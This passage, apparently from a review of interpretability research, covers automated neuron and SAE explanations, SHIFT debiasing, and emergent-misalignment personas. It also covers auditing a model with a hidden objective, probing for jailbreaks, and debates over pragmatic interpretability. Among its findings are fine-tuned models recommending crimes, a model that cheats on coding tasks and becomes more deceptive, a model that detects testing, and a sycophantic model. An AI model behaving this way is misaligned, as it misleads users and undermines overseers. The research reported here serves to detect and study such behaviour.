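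However, the verbaliser is a language model that has learned that Dallas is in Texas. Given an activation that contains only "Dallas" and "state capital", it could infer "Texas" and include it in the description. The sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin would then look like the model's reasoning, even though the verbaliser had added "Texas". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this kind of unsupported inference the most worrying possibility.

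A researcher could edit "Texas" to "California" in the description and steer the model with the difference. If the model then answered "Sacramento", that would show that it can use information about a state at this point, but not that it normally does. Copying the whole activation from a question about San Diego would not show this either, because the copy could carry over the city as well as the state. The researcher would have to find a smaller part of the activation that carries only the state. Lindsey and colleagues did this with latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento". An NLA can suggest that such a part exists, but cannot locate it, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence in the description.

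## What people have found out with the help of explanations

An explanation that is too imprecise to reconstruct a layer or locate a step in a computation may still help someone discover something that simpler methods would have missed.

### Decimals, Bible verses and rupees

Llama 3.1 8B can wrongly answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In 2024, Transluce used this mistake to demonstrate an interface called Monitor. It uses Choi and colleagues' descriptions to group the neurons most active on a prompt, and lets a user suppress a group. Some groups were about dates and others about Bible verses. This suggests a reason for the mistake, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model compared such numbers more accurately.

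The hypothesis came from the neuron descriptions, because a list of neuron numbers would not have made anyone think of the Bible. The intervention shows that these neurons contribute to the mistake, but not that the model treats the numbers as verses, because a neuron described as being about Bible verses may respond to any two numbers with punctuation between them. Anyone can also test the hypothesis without looking at neurons. If it is right, the model should make the mistake less often with numbers that could be neither dates nor verses, such as 54.83 and 54.9, and when the prompt says that the numbers are lengths in metres.

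A user describes a similar case in a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter that announced Monitor. Llama had answered that there are no "rs" in "berry". Monitor displayed groups of neurons about currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed them, Llama correctly answered that there are two. This is only one prompt, and many other interventions might also have changed the wrong answer. But few people would have thought of rupees as a possible cause, and it is easy to test by asking how often the letter "r" occurs in "berry". If Llama answers that question correctly, rewording is also a simpler fix than suppressing neurons.

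### Removing gender from a classifier

The SHIFT experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) is a better test of whether people understood the units correctly. The researchers trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could label them all correctly by detecting gender. On data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it was right only 61.9% of the time.

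The researchers found a circuit of 67 SAE latents that contribute to the classifier's answers. For each latent, they read the texts that activated it most and looked at which tokens became more or less likely when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to the task, including some that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. They did not use the balanced data's labels to judge the latents. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the balanced data, in per cent. If a classifier ignores gender, its accuracy on gender should be about 50%. The last column gives accuracy on profession for the group the classifier handled worst, out of four groups such as male nurses.

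| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Without the 55 latents people judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Without 55 latents chosen using the gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using the gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

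People who had only read about the latents did as well as a procedure that had the gender labels, and did better on the worst group. This is strong evidence that they judged the latents' contributions correctly. However, they read the texts rather than explanations written by a model, and they also had information about each latent's effects. So the result shows what good descriptions could achieve, but automatically generated ones might do worse.

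The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Their choice of units may partly explain this, since Arora and colleagues later found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the entries of a block's output vector as the neurons.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated SHIFT and turned it into a score for comparing SAEs:

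score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − original accuracy)

With the figures in the table, removing the 55 latents people had chosen gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, and removing the 55 neurons gives 0.44.

A much simpler method worked as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too easy to validate SHIFT, because an SAE could succeed with latents that only detect particular words, such as "she". The critics deleted gendered words from the biased training data and trained a classifier on another model's token embeddings, averaged over each biography. It reached 92.7% on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased data. The post gives these figures for a single training run, so the difference may be due to chance, but the method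 clearly removed the classifier's reliance on gender without using latents.

One can easily imagine biases that nobody could remove by deleting words. A commenter on the post warns that this is a weak defence of SHIFT, because SHIFT might fail on those biases too. Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind *Sparse Feature Circuits*, accepts that the result makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder problem. He thinks its main advantage is that people can use it to remove a bias they already know about without labelled examples that separate the bias from the intended task. He does not claim that it is good at discovering biases.

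A harder problem would test this, but a more recent study used the same dataset. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) trains a sparse linear classifier directly on SAE latents. A person then looks through the highest-ranked latents for any related to gender. This method took less computing time than SHIFT and used fewer latents. But the study does not show that the latents are needed for this task, because none of its six comparison methods deletes gendered words.

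### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE that has 2.1 million latents:

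1. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of these latents and kept the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction, which made them less misaligned.
4. They interpreted the ten latents by reading activating texts, having OpenAI's o3 write explanations with the 2023 method, and listing the tokens that each latent promotes.

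The most effective latent is active on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Several others are active on sarcasm, including one that is most active on long passages of satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training data. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these personas because they make bad advice more likely, and the model also takes on the characters' other behaviour.

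The explanations contributed this hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues had found the ten important latents by measurement and steering, and could have suppressed them without knowing what they stood for. Someone searching 2.1 million labels for signs of misalignment would probably have missed two of the ten, one labeled "mixed-genre textual corpus" and another about first-person narrative.

Several results fit the labels. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a latent for sarcasm in fiction more than models trained on subtly wrong advice did, and they also gave more satirical or absurd answers. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it give more factually wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". For models that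 reason in writing, simply reading that reasoning could therefore have suggested much the same hypothesis about personas. GPT-4o does not reason in writing, and Wang and colleagues say that they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions.

The toxic-persona latent also became more active before the main misalignment test detected a problem. Its activation increased substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the test score first rose above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored 0% on the main test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. Someone monitoring the latent could notice these changes without its label, but the label suggests what to test next.

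Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it easily, and were comparing the same model before and after a short period of training. To rely partly less on knowing about the misbehaviour, they also ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A developer who read 100 explanations after every fine-tuning run might therefore have noticed them, but would still have needed to know what to measure to establish that they cause misalignment.

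### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor usually does not know what to look for. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game reproduced this situation by having teams search for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Marks, who worked on the game, later reported that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline. Here, people could learn a lot from the training data without looking inside the model. He takes this mainly as a sign that people need interpretability less often than he had thought, and less as a point against SAEs in particular.

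In 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents equipped with its natural language autoencoders did better than baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data, and therefore without that shortcut. This is a more demanding test than the persona study, but researchers had planted the misalignment themselves and could recognise it when an agent found it.

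### Where simpler methods did better

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs had not helped them detect harmful intent in prompts. They compared classifiers that used a few SAE latents with a linear probe, which used the model's activations directly. On unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the linear probe was nearly perfect and the latents did worse. The team had expected the latents to do better, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Partly because of this result, they gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

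Marks objects that this does not test how well SAEs separate a model's concepts. Even if every latent had a perfectly clear meaning, he would not necessarily expect a classifier restricted to a few of them to do better on new data. He thinks a fairer test would have people read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones to use, as they did with SHIFT but not in this experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the experiment was only one of his reasons. He said that attempts on other tasks had also failed, researchers kept finding faults in SAEs, and the few successes seemed contrived or were cases of discovery. He also thinks the size of the gap matters, because if the latents had included the right concept, the classifier using them should at least have come close to the probe.

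*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on tasks closer to discovery. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding accidental correlations and low-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers say that the advantage of SAEs disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They had hoped for the opposite result, so bias against SAEs is an unlikely explanation. SAEs also did worse than simply prompting the model on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering models towards a given concept.

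Detecting harmful intent and steering towards a concept both start with a concept someone has already chosen, so a probe can use examples of it and a prompt can name it. Explanations should have more of an advantage when nobody has thought of the relevant concept, as with the rupees. But it is hard to tell how often they succeed in such cases, because researchers tend to publish the surprising explanations that turned out to be right and not the many that didn't lead to a discovery.

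### How explanations influence their readers

An explanation can also mislead a person who is checking it. When Kim and colleagues had three experts sort Gemma's latents with DECODE, the experts could see each latent's activating texts and the phrases the automatic explainers agreed on. Two experts formed their own idea from the texts before reading the phrases, while the third read the phrases first.

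For one latent, this third expert read the explanation "missing", found few texts that fitted it, and marked it as needing revision. Later the expert noticed expressions such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to well explained. The same thing happened with two other latents. Kim and colleagues attribute these reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and report no such effect in the two experts who had started with the texts. They recommend hiding explanations until the reader has looked at the evidence.

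The recommendation takes little effort to follow, but the evidence for it comes from three latents and one person. "Citation omitted" does relate to missing things, so the phrase may have helped the expert see a real pattern. A clearer test would randomize the order and include some explanations that belong to other latents. A reader who found confirmation for those too would be anchored by the explanations.

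The study also shows why people should keep checking explanations. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' judgments of 233 latents with reference judgments that one team member had made with help from Claude Opus 4.8. A rule based mainly on automatic scores identified only 10% of the latents with no coherent pattern and classified 58% of them as well explained. The experts identified 67–87% of these latents, depending on the session. But they also rejected more good explanations, accepting 55–75% of the well-explained latents, compared with 84% for the rule.

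Each expert made between 138 and 168 judgments in about two hours, and a classifier supplied the rest. Kim and colleagues measured overall agreement with the reference by averaging the F1 scores for five categories. Individual sessions scored between 0.37 and 0.41, hardly better than the rule's 0.36. When only the experts' own judgments were counted, the scores rose to between 0.60 and 0.65, so the classifier caused much of the error. The experts took between 45 and 56 seconds on average to decide whether a latent's explanation was adequate. At that pace, one person would need more than 200 hours to check all 16,384 latents for a single layer.

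Kim and colleagues asked whether people could recognise a good explanation, but not whether having one helps them predict what Gemma will do.

### What interpretability should aim for

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain a model in full. In *Introducing Transluce*, the company's founders say they want teams of AI agents to map the parts of an AI system and how they fit together. The strongest evidence for their approach is how quickly automation has improved. Choi and colleagues have described more neurons in one model than a person could check in a reasonable time. Agents can also run experiments, so better models might fix errors that come from reading too few texts. But descriptions of neurons have improved faster than explanations of how a model computes its outputs. When Arora and colleagues traced how a model produced unsafe advice about pills, some of the automatically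 generated names for groups of neurons suggested the opposite of the groups' effect.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that a complete account of how a large model works may not exist in a form people could use. They regard large models as complex systems whose behaviour does not reduce to a compact mechanism. If they are right, better explainers would produce more descriptions but never an account short enough to understand. Researchers looking for such accounts have produced some of the best evidence for this view. For example, Arora and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement had far too many edges for a person to read. One could reply that neurons may be the wrong units, and that training models with sparse weights has already made some circuits much smaller. Neither the agreement circuit nor the work on sparse weights settles how compactly one could describe the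 largest models.

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead and sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. In late 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from reverse-engineering whole models. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks it can test on today's models. It starts with prompting, steering, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and develops something more complex only if these fail, an approach the post calls "method minimalism".

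The comparisons with simpler methods are the best argument for this approach. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when someone was testing it, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. But a proxy task needs a measurable result, so a team that works only on proxy tasks may overlook problems that nobody has thought to measure. Nanda's team leaves some room for finding such problems by also recommending time-limited exploratory projects that end with a proxy task to check the findings.

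Marks agrees that interpretability should be useful, but attributes only about 35% of its expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He thinks more of the value lies in overseeing what a model is doing when no data can isolate the behaviour in question. For example, the available data might not show whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it expects its user to believe. Rough descriptions might be enough to tell these apart, and he doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate ones would add much. Another participant in the exchange doubts that the problem will arise in practice, because developers could put the same effort into creating the missing data. This would be easy for the gender of nurses and professors, but much harder for a model that tells people what they want to hear. Such a model's answers differ from an honest model's only where the user is wrong, so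 someone would have to know where that is.
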